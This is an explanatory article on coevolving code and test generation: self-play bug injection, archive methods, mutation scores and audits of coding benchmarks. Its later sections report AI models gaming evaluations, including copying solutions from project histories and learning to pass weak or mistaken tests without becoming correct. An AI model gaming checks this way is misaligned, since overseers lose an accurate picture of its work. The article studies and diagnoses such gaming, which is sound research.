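None of these studies shows that agreement can replace a reference indefinitely. Other recent work, including that of Xu and colleagues, still uses a reference during training. ZeroCoder's ten labelled problems suggest that a few trusted answers can help a great deal, both by providing rewards and by helping to adjust the selection rule. But rewards on every other problem still come from agreement, and the adjusted rule uses only that agreement even when the programs and tests misread the problem in the same way.

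## Why can a solution beat every current test and still fail ordinary cases?

A set of tests can be fair and solvable and still omit cases that a solution has to handle. In a coevolving search, the omitted cases also change from one generation to the next. Four programs for the largest-element task show the problem. A, B and D appeared earlier, and E, which is new, returns the larger of the first and last elements.

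| | `[3, 1]` → 3 | `[1, 3]` → 3 | `[1, 5, 2]` → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (last element) | fail | pass | fail |
| D (first element) | pass | fail | fail |
| E (larger of first and last) | pass | pass | fail |
| A (correct) | pass | pass | pass |

**Forgetting** is the return of a fixed fault after the test that caught it has been removed. Program C starts its maximum at 0, so it fails t3, `[-2, -7]` → -2. Suppose t3 drives C out of the population. Every remaining program passes t3, so t3 scores nothing, and tests that some program still fails replace it. If a mutation later sets a correct program's starting value back to 0, no current test detects the fault, and C can spread again.

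**Cycling** means that each side keeps returning to old strategies. If most programs are copies of B, tests like `[3, 1]` defeat them and multiply. Program D passes those tests, so it spreads. Then tests like `[1, 3]` defeat D and multiply, which brings B back. Both sides keep beating their current opponents without getting any better.

**Narrowing** means that solutions fit the current tests and lose, or never gain, more general ability. E passes every test if all the lists in the test population have two elements, but it fails on `[1, 5, 2]`, an ordinary list.

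### The number games

Cycling and narrowing are hard to see as they happen in real programs, because nobody knows how good each program is overall. *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) avoids this problem by using players that are only lists of numbers. Higher numbers are always better, so an observer can read a player's absolute fitness directly, while selection uses only contest results.

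In one of the games, two players compare the number on which they are closest, and the higher value wins. Funes and Pujals, in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, give three players that beat one another in a circle:

- (0, 0) beats (−1, 2), because their first numbers are closer and 0 is higher than −1.
- (−1, 2) beats (2, 1), because their second numbers are closer and 2 is higher than 1.
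- (2, 1) beats (0, 0), because their second numbers are closer and 1 is higher than 0.

A search that always replaces the current player with one that beats it can go from (2, 1) to (−1, 2) to (0, 0) and back to (2, 1). Every replacement wins its contest, but the sum of the player's numbers falls from 3 to 1 to 0 before returning to 3. In *Co-evolutionary Design II*, a lecture on these games, Noble describes a version with ten numbers per player in which selection pushed absolute fitness down, and notes that drift doesn't explain the fall.

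But a search can still make progress when wins form a circle. Funes and Pujals analysed the simplest possible search, which keeps one player and replaces it whenever a random mutant beats it. They proved that, on average, the player moves in the mean direction of the winning mutations. In the two-number game above, that direction is towards higher numbers, so the search improves steadily. The search wanders at random only if the winning directions cancel out exactly, and in that case a larger population doesn't help. In some other games the winning mutations lead the wrong way, and later players lose to earlier ones more and more often. So whether cycling does harm depends on the problem, and a designer usually can't tell in advance.

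To show narrowing, the rule changes so that two players are compared only on the number where they differ most, and the higher number wins. The player (9, 2, 2) then beats (5, 5, 5), because their first numbers differ by 4 and the others by only 3. The specialist wins although its numbers add up to 13 and the generalist's to 15. Once most contests depend on the first number, selection no longer acts on the other two, and mutations can lower them. Noble reports that with ten numbers, the players specialised in a few at a time and no true generalists evolved.

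### Keeping old tests

Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed a remedy for forgetting that they called the hall of fame. It works as follows:

1. At the end of each generation, store a copy of the best test.
2. In later generations, run each solution on the current tests and on a random sample of the stored ones.
3. Count both sets of results in the solution's score.

If the hall of fame contains t3, a program that sets its starting value back to 0 fails again whenever the sample includes t3. Code-A1's Mistake Book applies the same idea to language models.

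Stored tests can also stop the cycle between B and D, but in this example they don't stop the narrowing. With both `[3, 1]` and `[1, 3]` in use, B and D each fail one test, so a program that passes both scores higher than either. But E also passes both, and if the search has never tried a longer list, E can win and remain the winner.

The random sample in step 2 limits the computation, but it also weakens the protection. If the archive holds 1,000 tests and each generation uses ten of them, a particular test is used once every 100 generations on average. A fault that only this test exposes has plenty of time to spread between uses.

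### Sharing the credit for a defeat

Rosin and Belew also rewarded wins by resource sharing, in which all the individuals that defeat an opponent split one point. Cartlidge and Bullock compared this method with reduced virulence.

Suppose a population holds nine copies of B and one of D, and the tests are nine copies of `[3, 1]` and one `[1, 3]`. Without sharing, each `[3, 1]` earns 9 points, one for each B that fails it. `[1, 3]` earns only 1 point, from D, and will probably die out. With sharing, the nine copies of `[3, 1]` split the point from each B, so each copy earns 9 × 1/9 = 1. `[1, 3]` doesn't have to split the point from D, so it also earns 1. Selection no longer favors `[3, 1]` over the only test that D fails, so D can't take over without facing that test.

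Sharing slows cycling but can't prevent forgetting, because once no program in the population has C's fault, no test can receive credit for exposing it. De Jong and Pollack's *Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function* compared ways of selecting tests on a hard number game, and sharing failed there too.

### Treating every test as a separate goal

A total score doesn't show which tests a solution passed. If nine tests resemble `[3, 1]` and one resembles `[1, 3]`, D scores 9 and B scores 1, although each handles a kind of list that the other gets wrong. Pareto coevolution, which Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack developed, compares solutions test by test instead. One solution dominates another if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. Here neither B nor D dominates the other, which is a reason to keep both in the search. E dominates both of them, and A dominates E once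 the tests include `[1, 5, 2]`.

Noble and Watson tried this kind of selection on poker strategies, whose success depends heavily on who else is playing. Noble reports that it did better than standard coevolution.

The tests need a different goal, because a test that defeats every solution doesn't show which solution is better. De Jong and Pollack reward tests for distinguishing solutions. By their definition, a test distinguishes a from b if a does better on it than b, which for a pass/fail test means that a passes and b fails. The direction matters, since `[3, 1]` distinguishes D from B, but only a test like `[1, 3]` distinguishes B from D.

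They call a set of tests complete for a given group of solutions if it makes every distinction between them that any test could make. The three tests in the table at the start are complete for A, B, D and E. B passes one that D fails, and D passes one that B fails. No test in the set distinguishes B from E, and no fair test could, because E is right whenever the last element is the largest.

De Jong and Pollack prove that comparing solutions test by test on a complete set of tests gives the same preferences as comparing them on the abilities that matter, which nobody can observe directly. The theorem assumes that one solution is better than another in some respect exactly when some possible test distinguishes it from the other.

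To prove this, suppose a dominates b on a complete set, but b is better than a at something. By the assumption, some possible test distinguishes b from a. The complete set must then contain a test that b passes and a fails, so a can't dominate b. A similar argument works in the other direction.

### What a complete set costs

For n solutions, at most n² tests are enough, because each test in the set needs to add at least one new distinction between two solutions. That is far fewer than all possible inputs, but 100 solutions still have 9,900 ordered pairs, and running all 100 on 9,900 tests would take 990,000 runs per generation.

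Finding the tests is harder than running them. De Jong and Pollack can guarantee a complete set only in the limit, if the search has a chance of generating every possible test and keeps each one that makes a new distinction. If no test found so far distinguishes A from E, the two programs may be equivalent, or the search may not have tried a three-element list yet. No general procedure can determine which is true for arbitrary programs. The set may also stop being complete whenever new solutions appear.

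The DELPHI algorithm only approximates a complete set of tests. It holds 50 solutions and 50 tests, and each generation adds 50 new ones of each. A new solution must dominate an old one to replace it. A new test replaces its parent only if it separates every pair of solutions that the parent separates, and at least one more pair.

Some number games used to study coevolution make this failure likely. In the hardest one, solutions and tests are both lists of five numbers, and a test checks a solution only in the position where the test's own number is highest. If every test has its highest number in the same position, a solution can beat them all even if its other four numbers are low. The mutations made this worse, since 86% of those that raised one number lowered another, usually by more.

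De Jong and Pollack measured each solution by the lowest of its five numbers, which keeps rising only if all five improve. Averaged over 100 runs, this measure kept rising only in methods where nothing could replace a test except a better child of its own. The other methods neglected some of the five numbers, and the lowest even fell. This is good evidence that the way a search keeps its tests can prevent narrowing, at least in a game where every test is fair and the important abilities are just five numbers.

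Such strict rules for accepting new members can also stall the search. In *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive*, de Jong points out that earlier methods either had this problem or guaranteed progress only in limited cases. His archive never gets worse and can accept any improvement that its tests can detect.

### What an archive can't do

An archive preserves requirements that solutions have already met, but it can't add one that the search never found. If the stored tests are `[3, 1]`, `[1, 3]` and `[-2, -7]`, program E passes all three, and replaying them for another thousand generations won't reveal that it ignores the middle of a list. A person or a mutation has to produce a longer list before that flaw can show up.

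An archive also preserves wrong tests, and the usual criteria for storing a test often select them. In the original table of five tests, t4 has the wrong expected output and defeats the most programs, so a hall of fame that stores the best test would store t4. Sharing the credit would give the five tests 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 0.75, so t4 would still come first, and t5, which uses the forbidden empty list, would tie with the fair test t3.

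A search that rewards tests for distinguishing between programs drops t4 as long as every program fails it. But C passes t5 and the correct program A fails it, so a search that keeps every test making a new distinction must keep t5. No fair test can replace t5, because a correct program passes every fair test. Once D appears, the search must keep t4 too, because D passes it and A fails it. With t4 and t5 in the set, A no longer dominates C or D.

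De Jong and Pollack's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that a test never makes a worse solution look better. To meet that condition, a designer has to check each test against an oracle before storing it, and recheck the stored tests whenever somebody corrects the oracle.

### Bugs that a model plants for itself

Language models can also practise on problems they create themselves, and the same narrowing can occur. In each of the two systems described next, a single model plants bugs in working programs and then learns to repair them. The bugs are the changing opponent, as the tests were in the earlier searches. The unit tests used to check the repairs come from existing code and aren't adjusted to favour either breaking or repairing.

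Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained a model with 32 billion parameters on real software projects. The model first acts as an injector. It explores a project, works out how to run its tests, and writes two changes: one that breaks the code and another that removes or weakens the tests that would expose the bug. The same model then acts as a solver. It receives the broken project and the reverse of the test-weakening change, which shows what the repaired code has to do.

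In the list task, for example, the injector could set the starting value to 0 and delete t3. The solver would then receive C's code and t3, which specifies the behavior to restore.

Before the solver sees a bug, the system runs a series of checks:

- The test files must exist in the original project and include every file that the injector weakened.
- The original code must pass a minimum number of tests.
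- The bug must change a minimum number of files and make a minimum number of passing tests fail.
- Weakening the tests must make some of the failing tests pass, so that the bug is hidden.
- Undoing the change in any one file must make at least one failing test pass, which shows that each changed file contributes to the bug.

The system also deletes the project's version history, where the solver could look up the original code. Before it scores a repair, it restores the original test files, so the solver gains nothing by editing them.

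Wei and colleagues correctly say that their method needs no human-labelled issues or test commands. But the right answers still come from a fixed source outside the contest, because the checks require test files from the original project and the original code determines which of those tests count as passing.

The injector's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that repair the bug completely:

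- −1 if the bug fails a check
- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise

The injector's reward is 0.55 for a bug that the solver repairs in a quarter of its attempts, 0.1 for one it repairs in half, and −0.35 for one it repairs in three quarters. This rule favours bugs that are hard but possible to repair, much as Cartlidge's reduced virulence favoured tests that sometimes lose. The solver earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. A failed repair can also become a new bug for the solver, which adds the kind of mistakes that programmers make by accident.

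Training raised the model's success rate by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it outperformed a model trained on the same projects with human-written or human-curated issue descriptions and their tests. The benchmarks describe issues in ordinary language, which the solver never saw in self-play, so the gain can't come from practice with the same format.

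When Wei and colleagues replaced the difficulty reward with +1 for passing the checks and −1 for failing them, the results were nearly as good. They suspect that the injector can't learn enough about what makes a bug hard from a single noisy number.

The injector's instructions made a clearer difference. When Wei and colleagues just asked for bugs, the model made trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the solver learned the least. Telling the model to remove large pieces of code worked better, and mixing that with undoing real changes from the project's history worked best. People chose these kinds of bug, and programmers had made the changes in the history, so the variety didn't come from the contest alone.

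Wei and colleagues also trained a solver on a fixed collection of valid bugs from earlier self-play, and it did worse than a model trained with full self-play. The changing bugs in full self-play may explain part of the gap, but the comparison can't show how much, because the fixed-collection solver also got no practice at planting bugs, which involves finding tests and learning how a project works. That practice isn't enough by itself, since a model trained only to plant bugs got worse at repairing them.

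### When the bugs stop looking real

A bug can be valid, hard and repairable without resembling any mistake that people or models actually make. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, studied what happens when a model may plant any bug it likes. They used a 7-billion-parameter model and 900 short Python tasks, each with a correct program and fixed unit tests. Training works as follows:

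1. The model edits the correct program to produce four buggy versions. A version is valid if it runs and fails at least one test.
2. For each valid bug, the model sees the task, the broken program and the test output, and attempts four repairs.
3. A repair earns 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 otherwise.
4. A bug earns 1 if one, two or three of the four repairs succeed, −0.2 if all or none do, and −1 if it is invalid.

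To measure whether practice on these bugs carries over, Choi and colleagues built a benchmark of 127 tasks, each with four broken programs from different sources. People made the first by planting bugs in correct programs and the second by editing a language model's faulty drafts. The other two contain natural errors by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and gpt-oss-20b.

As intended, later bugs were harder for a fixed repairer, and later repairers fixed more bugs from a fixed generator. But while the model got better at repairing its own bugs, its repair rate on the realistic bugs rose at first and then fell. The fall was largest on bugs that people had written or edited.

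The remedy, Anchored Self-Play, uses 900 reference bugs drawn equally from the four sources, for tasks outside the benchmark's test set. Some of them replace generated bugs in the repairer's training. The generator also receives a small reward for realism, based on the same reference bugs. The system converts each edit that creates a bug into an embedding, a list of numbers, and compares it with the five most similar reference edits. The generator gains reward if the edit is more similar to them than its recent average, and loses reward if it is less similar.

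The table shows the percentage of benchmark bugs that each model repaired in one attempt.

| Source of the bugs | No training | Repairs only, with reference bugs | Self-play | Anchored self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human bugs | 58.3 | 58.3 | 63.7 | 65.0 |
| Human-edited drafts | 30.8 | 30.7 | 31.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen errors | 7.1 | 10.2 | 8.7 | 21.3 |
| gpt-oss errors | 7.0 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 21.3 |
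| Average | 25.8 | 27.9 | 29.1 | 36.1 |

Anchoring raised the average by 7.0 points over ordinary self-play. Most of the gain came on errors made by language models. On human bugs, the gain was only 1.3 points, or about two of the 127 bugs.

The gain isn't simply due to the extra training data from the reference bugs, because the model that practised only repairs trained on them too. In self-play, adding these bugs to the repairer's training raised the average by only 0.4 points and the similarity reward alone raised it by 1.8, but the two together raised it by 7.0. It isn't clear why. A second base model had a similar overall gain, from 21.6% to 30.5%, so the benefit is probably real even if its exact size is uncertain.

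The embeddings also show that anchored self-play produced bugs closer to realistic ones than ordinary self-play did. This is weaker evidence than the repair rates because the generator was rewarded for the same kind of similarity.

The evidence that drift does harm is less clear than the evidence that anchoring helps. In the table, ordinary self-play beats the untrained model on human bugs, 63.7% to 58.3%, so it kept some of its earlier gain despite the late decline. But another comparison in the paper gives ordinary self-play only 31.7% on human bugs and 20.9% on average, well below the untrained model. Choi and colleagues don't explain the difference. With the second base model, self-play ended slightly below the untrained model on human bugs, at 50.8% against 51.6%.

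Choi and colleagues point out that Wei and colleagues limited this kind of drift by restricting the injector to deletions and past changes, which also reduced variety. With reference bugs, the injector can make any edit, but somebody has to collect the bugs. As few as 50 gave some improvement, and unlike a hall of fame, they can introduce faults that the contest never produced.

The references also bias the model towards the kinds of faults they contain. When all the references came from human-written bugs, the model repaired 67.5% of human bugs, its best result for that category. It repaired only 11.0% of gpt-oss-20b's errors, compared with 12.6% for self-play without references.

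## How can one tell whether passing still means being correct?

A rising pass rate may only mean that the tests have become easier, and a steady one is just as hard to interpret. If programs pass half of their tests from the first generation to the last, at least three things could be happening:

- Programs and tests are improving together, like foxes and rabbits that both get faster, so that the foxes catch no more rabbits than before.
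- The search is cycling between programs like B, which returns the last element of a list, and D, which returns the first.
- Nothing is improving. Every program fails the half of the tests that are unfair and passes the other half, which are trivial.

The table compares two invented runs. In one, all the tests are fair and keep getting harder. In the other, half the tests are trivial and half are unfair. True accuracy is the share of all allowed inputs that the average program gets right.

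| Generation | Pass rate in both runs | True accuracy, fair tests getting harder | True accuracy, half trivial and half unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 100 | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| 200 | 50% | 95% | 60% |

Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call graphs of relative fitness over time "effectively meaningless" because each point is measured against different opponents.

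### Measure solutions outside the loop

The most direct check is to run the solutions on tests that the loop didn't produce. Sometimes these tests cover every case. For example, a 13-input network sorts every possible list if it sorts all 8,192 13-bit binary strings, by the zero-one principle.

Most programs accept far too many inputs to test them all, so a designer has to use a sample. If a program passes all n random tests, its failure rate on inputs drawn in the same way is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 1,000 tests, that is 0.3%. But a 13-input sorting network that missorts a single string would usually pass all 1,000, so a low failure rate isn't the same as correctness.

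Designers must also keep the outside results from guiding the training. If they repeatedly change the training to raise the outside score, the outside tests become another target, and Goodhart's law applies to them too.

The expected answers must also come from a source independent of the code being tested. Liang and colleagues give the example of a function that must return a sorted copy of a list and leave the original unchanged. Tests whose expected answers are copied from a program that sorts the original list could require the behaviour the task forbids. A description written from faulty code creates the same problem, even if the tester never sees the code.

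An outside score can show that accuracy has stopped rising, but it doesn't show why. The other checks help to find the cause.

### Compare solutions and tests from different times

In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed comparing opponents from different generations. The search saves the best solution and the best test from every generation. After the run, each saved solution is run against the saved tests from its own and all earlier generations. Each saved test is likewise run against the saved solutions from its own and all earlier generations, which shows how old solutions perform on later tests.

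Here is a small example with B and D:

| Best program | Test from generation 10: `[3, 1]` → 3 | Test from generation 20: `[1, 3]` → 3 | Test from generation 30: `[3, 1]` → 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 10: B | fail | pass | fail |
| Generation 20: D | pass | fail | pass |
| Generation 30: B | fail | pass | fail |

Each program fails the test from its own generation, so the ordinary record shows no change. The bottom row shows a cycle, because the program from generation 30 passes the test from generation 20 but fails the one from generation 10. In a run with steady progress, later programs would pass all the older tests, and older programs would fail more of the later tests.

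Real results are often less clear. Cliff and Miller displayed the contests as a grid of shaded cells, on which regular cycling should appear as diagonal bands. Cartlidge and Bullock produced such bands with simple rock-paper-scissors players that completed a cycle about every 40 generations. Irregular cycling instead produced a patchwork they call tartan, which random drift can also produce. Of the 22 published grids they found, 10 were tartan, 8 showed progress, 4 showed no progress and none had regular bands. Cartlidge and Bullock recommend adding an analysis designed for the problem, such as marking the generations in which a known strategy was dominant.

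Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish progress against current, past and new opponents. Cross-time comparison covers only opponents that the search has already produced, so even a clear pattern of progress doesn't show that a program will do well against new ones. For example, if the search has never tried a list longer than two elements, program E, which checks only the first and last elements, will have a perfect record.

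Later versions of Choi and colleagues' self-play model did better against fixed opponents, but their repair rate on realistic bugs eventually fell.

Unfair tests can cause the opposite mistake. C passes t5, the test with a forbidden empty list, but the correct program A fails it. If A replaces C, this looks like forgetting, so somebody has to check the test before blaming A.

### Run the tests on known programs

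The tests need their own evaluation outside the training loop. Running them on programs known to be correct measures their accuracy, and running them on deliberately broken programs measures their mutation score. These programs should stay the same throughout training, so that a change in either score comes from the tests.

Suppose A takes the first element as its maximum, then goes through the list and replaces the maximum whenever it finds a larger element. Of the three broken versions in the table, one reverses the comparison, one starts the maximum at 0, and one skips the last element.

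| Test | A (correct) | Reversed comparison | Starts at 0 | Skips last element |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[5]` → 5 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| `[5]` → 6 | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| `[3, 1]` → 3 | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| `[-2, -7]` → -2 | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| `[1, 3]` → 3 | pass | fail | pass | fail |

Accuracy alone isn't enough, because a tester can reach 100% by writing tests like the one in the first row, which catches no broken programs. Counting failures alone would reward the test in the second row, which fails every broken program but also the correct one, so a mutation score should count only tests that the correct program passes. Code-A1 multiplies accuracy by mutation score, but that product can stay level while one number rises and the other falls.

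Two perfect scores still don't prove that the tests are sufficient. The last three tests in the table are all correct, and together they catch all three broken versions, yet E passes them. E isn't a small change to A, so an automatic tool that makes small changes is unlikely to produce it. It therefore helps to add wrong programs that the coder wrote earlier to the collection of broken versions.

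Some changes also leave a program's behaviour the same. If A replaces its maximum whenever it finds a larger or equal element, it still returns the right answer for every list. No fair test can catch that version, so failing to catch it shouldn't count against the tests.

### What test writers achieve on UnLeakedTestBench

*Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced UnLeakedTestBench to measure both numbers. It contains 3,909 Python functions from open-source projects, all with many branches. Because a model might have memorised existing tests, Huang and colleagues kept only functions for which they found no tests in the collection the functions came from.

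The measurement works as follows:

1. The model reads a function and writes one test.
2. It then sees its earlier tests and writes a different one, until it has written five.
3. Accuracy is the share of the requested tests that run and pass on the original function.
4. A tool makes small changes to the function, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. The tests catch a changed version if they pass on the original and fail on that version.

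The original function serves as the oracle, so a test that expects one of its bugs counts as right.

The study covered 12 open models with up to 33 billion parameters. Their average accuracy over five tests was 12.6% in the results table but 41.32% in the abstract. The average mutation score was 20.3% with one test and 40.2% with five.

The mutation scores don't quite fit the definition either. With one test per function, only 12.7% of the tests passed on the original function. A test that fails on the original can't catch a fault, so the average score over all functions should be at most 12.7%, but the reported score is 20.3%. Huang and colleagues may have averaged over fewer functions or applied a looser rule. The scores are therefore a poor guide to the share of faults these models' tests would catch.

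Newer models have higher scores, but under different conditions. In *Ockhamareto*, Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a reward based mostly on mutation score. Its tests caught 49.9% of the changed versions on UnLeakedTestBench, using an average of 2.6 tests per function. A 27-billion-parameter model without this training scored 30.5%. Both models wrote all their tests at once, so their scores aren't comparable with the 2025 figures.

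A tester trained to raise its mutation score may become better at catching small artificial changes than real mistakes. *Ockhamareto* cites research that found a strong link between mutation scores and the detection of real faults. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a later study that found such a link only under restricted conditions.

Shi and colleagues studied what model-written tests leave out, using 14,320 tests that GPT-5.4 and three other recent models wrote for 895 complex Java functions. Of these, 19.7% didn't run successfully, and wrong expected results caused 15.6% of the test failures. The tests that did run included a negative argument in only 23.8% of the cases where one was relevant, and an empty argument in 38.8%. Such tests can miss faults like the one in Program C, which fails only when every number in the list is negative.

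A low mutation score can mean that tests don't run or that they check too little. *XREPOTEST* (2026) separates the two by also calculating the score for successful tests alone. The second score was higher for every model, and the paper concludes that getting tests to run was the main difficulty.

### Read the tests that separate nothing

A designer can still get a useful warning from the loop's own pass/fail tables, without extra test runs, by tracking the share of tests that every program passes and the share that every program fails.

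If more tests become trivial, the tests may be getting too easy, or the programs may have become correct. Accuracy on outside tests can usually distinguish the two. If there are more tests that no program passes, a person has to read some of them to find out whether they are unfair or just too hard for the current programs.

A modest sample gives a rough estimate of how many tests are unfair. If 20 of 50 randomly chosen tests that no program passes are unfair, the share among all such tests is probably between about 26% and 54%. Sampling tests that only some programs pass is also important, because these include unfair tests, like t5, that help wrong programs.

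Someone who checks tests by hand can miss rare faults. They can also overlook a misreading of the problem if they share it, so it helps if two people work out the expected outputs separately.

### When the outside standard is wrong

Tests used as an outside standard can have the same faults as tests inside the loop. SWE-bench Verified is a prominent example. Its 500 issues come from open-source Python projects, and three engineers reviewed each one before the set's release in 2024. A model has to repair the code without seeing the tests.

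OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems. OpenAI chose them because its o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts, so they weren't a random sample. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them.

According to the summary, the tests in these problems reject correct solutions, although the detailed results also include faults in the problem descriptions. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. For example, one problem's tests covered three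 bugs when its description covered only one. A further 5.1% had other faults.

The 82 faulty problems are 59.4% of the 138 examined, but only about 16% of the benchmark's 500. The other 362 may also contain faults, but probably at a much lower rate, since a model rarely passes unfair tests consistently.

When a model passes such tests, it may have seen the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

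A designer could watch for the same warning sign inside a coevolving loop by keeping some of the tester's wrong tests and tracking the share of programs that pass them. A rising share would mean that p00 is rising and that the coder is learning the tester's mistakes.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. AI agents reviewed these tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. A separate review, with five engineers per task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. The 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag received neither review,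 so the estimate leaves out any faults among them.

The company ran these audits itself on benchmarks that measure its models, and finding faulty tests makes the models' failures look less serious. Some independent evidence supports the audits. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of the whole set, judges 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

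Broken tasks can also raise a model's score. The engineers found that the main fault in 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks was tests too weak to reject incomplete repairs. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so at least 10 percentage points of that score came from broken tasks.

Wei and colleagues used both benchmarks to measure their self-play model. A task that no correct repair can pass adds nothing to the score before or after training, so it can't create a gain. But weak tests can raise the score if training teaches the model to write incomplete repairs that pass.

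Weak tests are an old problem. In 2023, EvalPlus added many more test inputs to HumanEval, a popular set of short Python tasks, to create HumanEval+. When Sun and colleagues later compared rules for selecting programs, randomly chosen programs scored almost 10 points lower on HumanEval+ than on HumanEval, because many incorrect programs had passed the original tests.

A designer can check an outside standard by running several correct programs against it, preferably written by different people. The programs should differ in ways the task permits, such as the order in which they return several answers. If one fails, the standard may be enforcing a choice that the task leaves open. The designer can then run programs known to be wrong, and if any pass, the standard is too weak.

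### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a team trains a coder and a tester for 200 steps and records the following results. All the figures are invented.

| Measure | Step 0 | Step 100 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on current tests | 50% | 68% | 85% |
| Accuracy on outside tests | 42% | 43% | 42% |
| Tests that a correct program passes | 80% | 88% | 95% |
| Mutation score | 60% | 42% | 25% |
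| Tests that every program passes | 15% | 38% | 62% |
| Tests that every program fails | 10% | 7% | 3% |

The pass rate has risen by 35 points, but outside accuracy hasn't changed. The falling mutation score and the growing share of trivial tests suggest that the tester has learned to write correct but easy tests. The coder may also have learned to match the tester's wrong answers, but that can't explain most of the rise, because only 5% of the tests are wrong at step 200.

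Cross-time comparison can confirm this:

| | Tests from step 0 | Tests from step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs from step 0 | 50% | 84% |
| Programs from step 200 | 51% | 85% |

The new programs do only one point better than the old ones on either set of tests. Switching to the new tests raises the pass rate by 34 points for both, so nearly all of the apparent progress came from easier tests.

The team should still read some of the outside tests that the programs fail, in case unfair tests are hiding an improvement. If those tests are sound, the team should then examine the tester's reward, which probably gives too much weight to being right and too little to exposing wrong programs. Training the coder for longer on the same tests would probably raise the pass rate further without making its programs more correct.
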